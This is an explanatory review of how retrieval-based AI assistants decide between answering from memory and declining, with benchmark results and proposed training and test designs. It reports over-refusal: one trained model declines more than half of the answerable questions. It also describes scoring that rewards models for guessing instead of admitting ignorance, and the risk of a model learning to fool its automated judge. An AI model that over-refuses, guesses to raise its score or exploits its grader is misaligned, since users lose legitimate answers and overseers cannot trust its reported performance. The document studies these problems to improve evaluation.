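In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) use a different rule. Their method, Trust-Align, trains a model to decline whenever the documents lack the answer, even if the model remembers it. They accept that models are expected to use memory in many applications, but they chose to study complete reliance on documents.

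They took about 10,000 questions from three public datasets, favouring ones that are hard to answer without extra information. They paired these with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 examples. For unanswerable examples, they picked documents that resembled the right ones but didn't contain the answer, like the handbook's "Maternity leave" page. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers from known facts, with citations, and the preferred refusal was a standard apology. To get realistic bad replies, they fine-tuned a small model, collected about 40,000 of its faulty responses and kept the worst half. They then ran DPO on the resulting 19,000 pairs.

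Across nine models and three datasets, the trained models beat the competing methods in 26 of 27 comparisons on the average of their scores for declining the right questions, answering correctly and citing accurately. For Llama-3-8B, the score for declining the right questions was 24 to 48 points higher than with a leading competing method. Results for correct answers were mixed, and on one dataset only two of the nine models improved. The scoring gives no credit for correct answers that aren't in the documents, so these gains don't show that the models became more useful to someone who would welcome an answer from memory.

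Unlike the sufficient-context test, Trust-Align counts a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. If the HR pages covered full pay but not the length of leave, the whole question would count as answerable, and the preferred reply would not have to mention the missing half.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded models for explaining what is missing. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each question and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. About 30% of the questions in this stage were unanswerable, typically maths problems that left out something essential. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

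| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation of what is missing |

These values encourage more guessing than they may appear to. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and p the chance that the model's answer would be right if the question were answerable. Answering has an expected reward of (1 − u)p. Declining with a correct explanation has an expected reward of u − (1 − u). Declining is better only when

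u > (1 + p) / (2 + p)

Even a model that is certain to get the answer wrong (p = 0) should therefore guess unless it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. If p is close to 1, u has to exceed about two thirds before the model should stop guessing. The labels record whether the question is answerable, not whether the model can answer it, so a model that can't solve an answerable problem gets more reward for guessing than for admitting it can't. That may be acceptable in maths practice, where a wrong answer does little harm, but an HR assistant needs a penalty for wrong answers.

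The reward for explanations is more useful. Under a similar scheme, "The pages don't say how many weeks the company pays in full" would earn more than a bare "I don't know". Liang and colleagues report that their small model was competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions.

Another approach is to train a model to choose between its memory and the supplied passage. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, built a dataset of 36,266 multiple-choice questions for this purpose, with four settings. In the first, the passage and the memory are both right. In the second, the researchers replaced the correct name in the passage with a wrong one, so only memory is right. In the third, the fact is newer than the model's training, so only the passage is right. In the fourth, memory is out of date and the passage is wrong, so the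 correct choice is "I don't know".

The BRIDGE system uses reinforcement learning to train a small module that reads a question and divides 100% between retrieval and memory. The module earns 3 points for favoring the right one, 1 for correct formatting, 1 for percentages that add up to 100, and up to about 1 more if its reasoning resembles that of a larger model. The percentages determine how many follow-up questions go to the search engine and how many to the model's memory. An 80–20 split of five questions would send four to search and one to memory. Fixed rules then compare the results and determine whether to trust both sets, trust one or decline to answer.

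Dai and colleagues report accuracy 5–15% higher than competing methods. For the HR assistant, a module like this might learn that memory can supply the legal length of leave but not the firm's own terms. But training on their dataset wouldn't teach it that, because the dataset separates older public facts from newer ones and contains no private facts. They also supplied the "memory" as written text, so that every model would have the same information. This makes comparisons fairer but avoids having to find out which facts a particular model has learned.

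The most drastic option is to keep facts out of memory. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A model trained on that text can learn grammar and reasoning but has little chance to learn facts about anyone in particular. The software that replaced the names also hides those in each user's question and documents, then restores them in the reply. For each model trained this way, the researchers trained another of the same size on the original text.

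The masked models could answer very few questions from memory. On one set of factual questions without documents, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 3.8%. With documents, the masked models usually did better than the ordinary ones. In a test with Wikipedia passages, a masked 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, while the ordinary one scored 35.7. The masked model also declined more questions (19% against 11%). When the models could decide whether to search, the masked one searched more often (56% against 41%) and gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2% against 21.5%).

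These models were tiny by current standards, trained on at most 20 billion tokens, or word fragments, and fine-tuned separately for each test. An ordinary model of that size recalls few facts, so removing that memory does little harm, but a leading model would lose far more. Cohen and colleagues also left numbers and dates unmasked, so a masked model might still produce a plausible "twelve weeks" for an employer's maternity scheme, even though it probably couldn't recall how long maternity leave is in the UK.

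The methods therefore build in different answers to a question that ought to be the operator's to decide:

| Method | If only the model's memory has the answer |
|---|---|
| Divide-Then-Align | Answer from memory, with no flag |
| Trust-Align | Decline |
| Abstain-R1 | No fixed rule; depends on whether the dataset labels the question answerable |
| BRIDGE | Answer from memory |
| Knowledgeless models | Little memory to answer from |

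### What training costs

Adding some examples of "I don't know" to the training data can fail completely. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages. In one version, every example had the true answer. In another, they replaced 400 answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know". In a third, they replaced 400 answers to questions with insufficient context. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, the results were:

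| Mistral 7B with passages | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| True answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| 400 random refusals | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| 400 refusals for insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

All three versions, including the two trained on refusals, declined questions less often than the original model. On HotpotQA, the share of questions declined also fell, from 9.2% to 2% or less.

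The training data may explain much of this. Joren and colleagues used HotpotQA questions, only 44% of which had sufficient context, so a sample of 2,000 would include about 1,120 with insufficient context. They replaced the answers to 400 of those with refusals and left the true answers on the other 720 or so. The model therefore saw more examples of answering from insufficient passages than of declining. Training was also unstable, and they kept the version with the most correct answers, which favours models that rarely decline.

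Sun and colleagues found that the share of training examples with "I don't know" as the preferred reply made an enormous difference:

| Share of examples that prefer "I don't know" | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined when neither store had the answer | 0.2% | 31.9% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Right when only memory had the answer | 82.6% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 47.0% |
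| Right answers and justified refusals | 48.2% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 64.1% | 51.1% |

At 10%, the model hardly ever declined to answer. Between 50% and 70%, it correctly declined many more questions but used memory less well. At 90%, it correctly declined almost no additional questions and gave far fewer right answers. An operator who wants answers from memory to be flagged might prefer the 50% version to the one with the best overall score.

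Overall accuracy rose from 47.8% with 1,000 training pairs to 64.1% with 5,000, then fell to 56.2% with 10,000. Sun and colleagues suspect that the largest set contained more faulty examples.

Thakur and colleagues used the *Minecraft* questions in *DeclineCraft* to test three models that other researchers had trained to decline. With one search, Trust-Align training raised the correct-decline rate from 35.7% to 89.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.0% to 89.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. But both trained models attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions.

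| With one search | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| Abstain-R1's starting model, with the same prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 87.7% | 78.7% |

Training improved one of the two rates in these models but worsened the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 while attempting more of the answerable ones. Much of Abstain-R1's apparent gain came from its prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the starting model correctly declined 35.7% of unanswerable questions. Abstain-R1's prompt alone raised that to 75.7%, and training added another 12 points.

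Trust-Align's documents-only rule doesn't explain most of its refusals. The search returned the passage the question came from for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model following the rule perfectly should have attempted most of them. The model also didn't selectively refuse the questions it would have got wrong. On the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B refused, the model it was trained from had an accuracy score of 43.2%, not far below its 49.1% on all the answerable questions.

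If an HR assistant's documents answered 95 of every 100 questions, Trust-Align 3B would at these rates decline about 54 of those 95. It would correctly decline only about three more of the other five than its starting model would. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Trust-Align was trained on different kinds of question and Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved passages. But the results are still a realistic warning, because an operator's documents will also differ from the training data.

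### A proposal for training flagged memory answers

None of these methods trains a model to give facts from memory, label them as such, and stop when the operator objects. The following design is an untested proposal, though parts of it have precedents. Trust-Align trains models to cite the documents behind each claim, and Sun and colleagues point to earlier work on teaching models to express their confidence in words.

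The training data would need to pair the same question and pages with different instructions. If every example that limits the assistant to the documents came from one subject, and every example that lets it answer from memory came from another, the model could learn to associate the rule with the subject. With matched examples, it can get the right reply only by following the instruction. The wording of the instructions should also vary, so that the model doesn't learn to respond to only one phrasing.

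| Part of the question | Documents-only instruction | Memory allowed | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pages cover it | Answer from the pages | Answer from the pages | Answer from the pages |
| Only memory is reliable | Decline | Flagged memory answer | Flagged memory answer if it is a well-known public fact; otherwise decline |
| Neither can supply it | Decline, and suggest where to look | Decline, and suggest where to look | Decline, and suggest where to look |

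Developers could sort the parts much as Sun and colleagues do, by testing the particular model's memory without documents and rating the pages separately. They should repeat the memory test during training, because fine-tuning can change what a model recalls. For private facts, they could write handbooks for invented employers. No model can remember an invented firm's maternity terms, so any figure it gives for them that isn't in the pages must be a guess. Questions that mix those terms with real employment law would produce many cases like the employee's.

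Training should reward each part of the reply separately. Otherwise, a model could earn a good overall score by answering one half well and skipping the other. For example, suppose the supplied pages don't give the legal length of leave, but the model reliably remembers it. One possible scheme adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 4 for a wrong one, or 2 if the model flagged it. It also subtracts 1.5 for a missing or false source label, 1.5 for breaking an instruction to use only the documents, and 0.25 for declining unnecessarily.

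| Reply about the length of leave | Documents-only instruction | Memory allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "52 weeks", flagged as memory | −0.5 | 1 |
| "52 weeks", no flag | −2 | −0.5 |
| Declines | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong figure, flagged as memory | −3.5 | −2 |
| Wrong figure, no flag | −7 | −5.5 |

Declining is the best reply under the documents-only instruction, and the flagged answer is best when memory is allowed. An unflagged answer scores below declining in both columns even when it is right, so the model can't raise its score by leaving out where a figure came from.

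The penalty for over-declining has to be small. Liang and colleagues deduct a full point for declining an answerable question, which is a useful precedent but too large a penalty here. If a model loses d points for declining when its answer would have been right, the threshold for answering becomes k/(k + 1 + d). With a flag that reduces k to 2, a d of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5, so the model would learn to give answers that are as likely to be wrong as right. A d of 0.25 lowers it only to about 0.62.

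Checking the labels is harder than setting the numbers. When a page and the model's memory both contain "52 weeks", nobody can see directly which one the model used. But a grader can check whether the pages support the figure, which is what the employee needs to know. The reply should credit the pages if they support the figure and flag it if they don't.

The grader would often be another model, and its mistakes would affect what the assistant learns. Judges struggled to spot slight overstatements in Mohammadi's test, so a model trained on their verdicts could learn to overstate in ways they miss. Liang and colleagues chose a strict judge for training partly to limit this kind of exploitation, and used a different, stronger one for the final evaluation. Developers could also have people label a sample of replies throughout training, especially those with the highest rewards.

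An operator who can edit the assistant's instructions should try that before paying for training. In Mohammadi's test, adding one sentence to the instructions stopped most unsupported claims. Training is more useful to developers of general models, whose customers often leave out such an instruction.

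## How should this behaviour be tested?

Operators who rewrite an assistant's instructions and developers who retrain its model need to test whether the change helped. The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing instead can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

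Kalai and colleagues give an example in their results for two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Neither model had documents to work from.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.67 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −2.87 |

Accuracy is higher for o4-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5 mini. Under the scoring rule for memory answers, shown in the last column, GPT-5 mini scores higher, but both models would have done better by declining every question. When the prompt required both models always to guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5 mini's lower accuracy came from declining more often, not from having less knowledge.

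The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including science exam questions, competition maths, programming tasks and a very hard general test, Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real chats out of ten. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a made-up answer. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

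The review covers only headline tests. HELM, one of the leaderboards, belongs to a collection of hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose models and methods by the headline scores, so extra hallucination tests may not change much.

Researchers tested the argument that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. They used a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four leading models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, which fell from 71% to 61%, and Grok 4, which fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. When each wrong answer lost a point, however, the safeguard raised all four scores, from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini and from 0.02 to 0.21 for Grok. The experiment shows that the incentive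 to guess exists, but not how much of today's guessing it explains.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, but they concede that real users rarely state one. An operator testing an HR assistant should leave the rule out, because employees won't include it either.

There is little evidence of change since 2025. The 2026 article reuses leaderboard data from June 2025, so it can't show whether those leaderboards have changed. It also cites a newer "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. That sets k at 1, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which is too lenient for many uses. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate beside accuracy on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5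 set an accuracy record of 57% on that benchmark in April 2026, but gave confident wrong answers to nearly nine in ten questions that went beyond its knowledge. Both measures supplement accuracy rather than replace it, and neither covers what an assistant does when its documents fail.

### A test of three commercial products

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested that directly in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and collected one web page for each. They found that 982 of the pages contained the answer and 18 didn't. They kept those 18 questions without replacing the pages, and call them "knowledge-gap canaries", meaning questions whose answers aren't in the collection.

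The test compared three products, each given the same 1,000 pages: CustomGPT.ai running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's file search on GPT-5.4, and Google's File Search on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 without documents served as a baseline. Each system answered every question three times, in a fresh session each time, which gave 54 trials per product where the pages didn't contain the answer.

A small model first sorted replies into attempts and refusals. Three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then marked each attempt blind to which product it came from, and the majority decided. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −4 and a refusal 0. On the 18 absent-answer questions, any attempt scored −4, even if it was true. The products were not given the scoring rule.

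| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 | −1.933 |
| Right, of all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 28.6% |
| Declined | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Right, when it answered | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 34.0% |
| Absent-answer trials answered | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | – |
| Of those, true | 6 | 33 | 6 | – |

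The products differed in when they answered, but their answers were almost equally accurate. Gemini had the highest overall accuracy because it answered nearly everything, including all but one of the trials for which it had no source. OpenAI had the best score, even when the researchers changed the penalty to 1, 2 or 9.

CustomGPT.ai also declined 289 times when the collection contained the answer, about one in ten such trials. The published rates imply that OpenAI declined in about one in fifty, though it was nearly as careful when the answer was missing. In 258 of the 289 cases, CustomGPT.ai's search had returned no citations. The model may have responded sensibly to what it received, but the employee would still get a refusal to a question the handbook answers.

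Citations did not guarantee correct answers either. Excluding the absent-answer questions, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini gave 70, nearly all with retrieved sources attached.

The study has serious limits. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai. They released their logs, kept the judging blind and reported that their product came last of the three on the main score. But they also chose to highlight absent-answer trials, where their product answered least often. It answered 3 of the 18 questions and OpenAI answered 4, a difference that is not statistically significant.

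Eighteen questions is also very few. Repeating each one three times adds little information, because a product usually does the same thing each time. If CustomGPT.ai's 16.7% is treated as 3 questions out of 18, its true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 39%. The difference from Gemini is far too large to be chance. But these 18 questions are just the ones whose web pages happened to omit the fact, rather than a set someone designed.

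The prompts also differed. OpenAI and Gemini received a message that told them to ground their answers in the documents and gave them wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message for each request, so it used a general persona that lacked this wording. That makes CustomGPT.ai's low rate more impressive and Gemini's high rate harder to excuse. The underlying models differed as well, and a usage quota prevented the researchers from testing Google's larger Pro model. The results therefore describe three particular set-ups in August 2026 rather than the companies' search technology in general.

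### When should a true answer lose points?

Of the 74 answers that the products gave without support, 45 were true. The study scores each of these −4, the same as an invented answer. In defence of this, Do Rosario and colleagues argue that a product that answers from memory on public facts will do the same with private contracts or medical records, where it has no correct answer to remember. They acknowledge that they didn't test this.

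The choice matters more when the documents fail more often. Fewer than 2% of the study's questions lacked an answer in the documents, so the rule barely affects the overall scores. The table shows scores recalculated from the published counts, first for the study's own mix of questions and then for a collection that lacks the answer to one question in ten.

| Score with k = 4 | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
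|---|---|---|---|
| Study's mix; true memory answers score −4 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Study's mix; true memory answers score 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| One in ten absent; true memory answers score −4 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| One in ten absent; true memory answers score 1 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When one answer in ten is missing from the sources, Gemini is either far behind CustomGPT.ai or level with it, depending only on how the test scores true answers from memory. A buyer who looks only at the overall score accepts the test designer's view of how to treat those answers, probably without noticing.

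The strict scoring is right when the operator has forbidden answers from memory. For example, a law firm that wants every statement traceable to its own files can't use a true statement from elsewhere. The strict scoring is also right when nobody could know the answer without the documents. If the question is about maternity pay at an invented firm, an assistant that gives the correct figure without the documents has guessed it by luck.

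The study's scoring penalises useful answers from memory even when the operator allows them, the fact is public and the reply says where it came from. An assistant that answers "52 weeks, from general knowledge" and then declines to guess the firm's terms for full pay has shown the judgement an HR department should want, but the study would record its first answer as a violation. All the questions whose answers were missing from the sources concerned public facts, so the study couldn't have distinguished this assistant from one that also invents the firm's terms.

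Giving full credit for every true answer would be too generous. Of the 74 answers, 61% were true, well short of the 80% needed to make answering worthwhile when k is 4. Even if flags had halved the harm of the 29 false answers, the products would have scored lower than if they had declined all 74. Some of the 45 true answers may have been confident recall and others lucky guesses, and the marking doesn't separate them.

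A flat score of −4 also gives no credit for correct answers. Gemini's 33 true and 20 false answers received the same total penalty as 53 false answers would have. The study defines grounding violations and factual errors separately, and its results would be more useful if it also scored them separately.

### One reply, several verdicts

Other benchmarks differ on the same point. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, which writes test questions for any collection of documents. It covers six kinds of request that an assistant shouldn't simply answer, such as vague questions, questions with false assumptions and questions the documents don't answer. To write the last kind, the software picks out key phrases from the collection, finds recent news articles about them, has a model write a question from each article,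 and checks that the closest passages in the collection don't answer it.

Peng and colleagues then score each reply in two ways. The "acceptable ratio" is the share of replies to missing-answer questions that refuse or point out that the documents lack the data. The "unanswered ratio" is how often the system left the question unanswered. A reply that gives "52 weeks" but notes that the documents lack the figure would therefore appear to pass the first measure and fail the second.

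RefusalBench alters questions and passages to test whether a model declines when its passages don't support an answer. According to Thakur and colleagues, it and FaithEval both require models to answer only from the supplied text. FaithEval includes passages that lack the answer, contradict each other or contradict reality. AbstentionBench combines many sets of questions, including some that come without documents and whose answers changed after the models were trained. As Mohammadi describes it, Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer.

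Suppose the question is only how long maternity leave is by law, and the handbook pages don't cover it. One assistant replies: "The pages don't cover this, but from general knowledge it is 52 weeks." Another replies only that the pages don't cover it. Applying each test's criteria by hand gives these verdicts:

| Test | What it counts as correct | Flagged "52 weeks" | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
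| Ordinary accuracy | The true answer | Pass | Fail |
| The commercial study | Declining | Fail | Pass |
| RefusalBench | Declining when the passages don't support an answer | Fail | Pass |
| UAEval4RAG, acceptable ratio | Refusing, or pointing out the missing data | Pass | Pass |
| UAEval4RAG, unanswered ratio | Leaving the question unanswered | Fail | Pass |
| FaithEval | Staying within the supplied text | Fail | Pass |
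| AbstentionBench | Declining only if the question can't be answered; here there would be no documents | Pass | Fail |
| Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark | Answering only as far as the evidence allows | Probably fail | Probably pass |

Each of these verdicts is correct under the instruction its test assumes, but the HR firm may not have given that instruction. A high score on one of these tests is therefore evidence about an assistant only if the operator wants the behaviour that the test rewards.

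The tests also score answers based on false documents differently. If the assistant is given only the old handbook and replies "eight weeks at full pay", FaithEval rewards it for being faithful to the text. Setiawan's test of misleading passages would mark the same kind of reply as a failure.

Tests also differ in how they score a reply that denies the question's premise. Peng and colleagues teach their judge what counts as unanswered with the reply "Starbucks does not serve meals" to a question about how many meals Starbucks serves daily. If the judge treated "the firm offers no enhanced maternity pay" the same way, it would count an unsupported denial as a success. Thakur and colleagues would count it as a failure.

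Even one benchmark's rules can conflict. Peng and colleagues' written criteria allow an assistant to simply refuse a vague question, but the prompt for their judge gives "I don't know" as an example of an unacceptable reply to "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?", because the assistant should have asked which country the user meant. An operator who adopts a published benchmark should therefore read the judge's prompt as well as the description of the score.

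### A proposed test

Nobody has yet tried the following proposed design. It varies whether the sources are sufficient, whether the model's memory is reliable, and what the operator has instructed. The expected responses follow those in the proposed training data, with an added case where the sources and the model's memory disagree.

| Sources | Memory | Documents-only instruction | Memory allowed | No instruction |
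|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Reliable, and agrees | Answer from the pages | Answer from the pages | Answer from the pages |
| Sufficient | Reliable, but disagrees | Give the pages' answer, with their date | Give the pages' answer and flag the conflict | Give the pages' answer and flag the conflict |
| Sufficient | Unreliable | Answer from the pages | Answer from the pages | Answer from the pages |
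| Insufficient | Reliable | Decline | Flagged memory answer | Flagged memory answer for a well-known public fact; otherwise decline |
| Insufficient | Unreliable | Decline, and suggest where to look | Decline, and suggest where to look | Decline, and suggest where to look |

The second row covers a handbook that misstates the law. The third includes the old handbook that gives eight weeks at full pay, which the assistant has no way of knowing is wrong. The assistant should not be marked down for repeating that page, because the fault lies in the operator's filing rather than the assistant's judgement. A separate check on the documents should catch the error.

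A tester can pair one question with either a page that answers it or a related page that doesn't, and try each pairing with three different instructions, which makes six versions. If the assistant's behaviour changes when only the instruction does, the instruction must be the cause.

Memory is harder to vary, because models differ in what they recall. To compare products fairly, the test can use well-known public facts that every serious model should recall, such as the legal length of leave, and the terms of invented employers, which no model can recall. The tester should still ask each model the public questions several times without documents, and drop any question that a model gets wrong. Facts that models may or may not recall need a separate test that penalises wrong answers.

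The wording of the test questions must not reveal which ones lack answers. Thakur and colleagues dropped questions containing cues such as "new", "recently" or a month. They also allowed at most ten questions from any one page, so that a few pages couldn't dominate the results. An HR team could take the same precautions with its own collection.

Each part of a reply then gets three separate marks:

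- **Answer:** right, wrong or none.
- **Source label:** correct, missing or false.
- **Declining:** justified, unnecessary or not applicable. A premise denial counts as an unsupported answer, and saying nothing about a part doesn't count as declining.

The rule about silence differs from Mohammadi's scoring, which accepts silence on a part of the question that the material doesn't cover. That makes sense for measuring unsupported claims, but an employee who asks two questions and gets one answer may not realise that the assistant found nothing on the other.

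Take the fourth row of the table of expected responses, with the employee's question about the legal length of leave. The pages explain whom to notify and nothing else, and the model reliably recalls 52 weeks. Six possible replies would receive these marks:

| Reply | Answer | Source label | Declining | Documents-only | Memory allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "52 weeks, from general knowledge, not the handbook" | Right | Correct | – | Fail | Pass |
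| "52 weeks" | Right | Missing | – | Fail | Fail |
| "The handbook gives 52 weeks" | Right | False | – | Fail | Fail |
| "39 weeks, from general knowledge" | Wrong | Correct | – | Fail | Fail |
| "There is no legal right to leave" | Wrong | Missing | – | Fail | Fail |
| "The pages I have don't cover this" | None | – | Justified only under a documents-only instruction | Pass | Fail |

With no instruction, the verdicts are the same as when memory is allowed, because this is a well-known public fact. The fourth reply confuses the length of leave with the 39 weeks of statutory pay. The mistake is plausible, but it still counts against the reply even though the label is correct.

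The separate marks matter because failures with the same verdict need different remedies. An assistant that often leaves out the label needs a clearer instruction about labels, while one that recalls the wrong figure shouldn't answer that kind of question from memory.

The employee's second question is scored separately. If the assistant gives the flagged 52-week figure and adds that most firms pay twelve weeks in full, it passes the first question when answering from memory is allowed, but fails the second.

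### Running the test and reading the results

For each instruction, an operator should report separate rates of wrong answers, missing or false labels, forbidden answers from memory, premise denials and unnecessary refusals. It can then weight these rates by how often its own documents fail and how much harm each fault does, as in the recalculated scores for the commercial products.

Another useful figure is the share of questions with insufficient sources but reliable memory on which the assistant passes under all three instructions. An assistant that always declines passes only the documents-only version, and one that always gives a flagged answer passes only the other two. Both would score zero, because a high score requires following whichever instruction is given.

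The test should use many more than 18 questions. If an assistant answered 17% of 200 absent-answer questions, the true rate would probably lie between about 12% and 23%, which is narrow enough to compare most products. Adding questions helps more than adding repeats, though some repeats are still necessary. Mohammadi ran one test case ten times with the model's randomness setting at zero and got the same verdict nine times. The following week, three more runs all gave the opposite verdict. Spreading the repeats over several days would catch such shifts.

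The operator should test the model with fixed pages, to assess its judgement against known sources, and also test the whole product, including search, to see what employees will experience. CustomGPT.ai's 258 refusals without citations show why both tests are necessary. If the search returned nothing, the model may have been right to decline, but the product still failed. Saving the retrieved passages with each reply lets the operator tell whether to repair the search or the instructions.

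Automatic judges can do most of the marking, but people need to check them on every category. In Thakur and colleagues' test, the judge matched the majority view of three people on 96% of 70 replies, and most of the disagreements involved replies that admitted ignorance and then denied a premise. Peng and colleagues' judges matched human labels of acceptable replies only 81% to 84% of the time. Errors that common could account for a difference of a few points between two assistants.

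The software that sorts replies also needs checking. Before their main run, Do Rosario and colleagues found that the model separating attempts from refusals was failing silently, and that its fallback would have marked every refusal as a wrong answer. The most cautious product would then have looked like the worst. A tester can guard against this by first running the sorter on a few obvious refusals and flagged answers and checking its marks by hand.

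Cost shouldn't prevent these tests. The commercial study made about 16,000 calls to the products and collected 33,000 judges' votes for under $900. Testing 200 questions in six versions, three times each, would require 3,600 replies.
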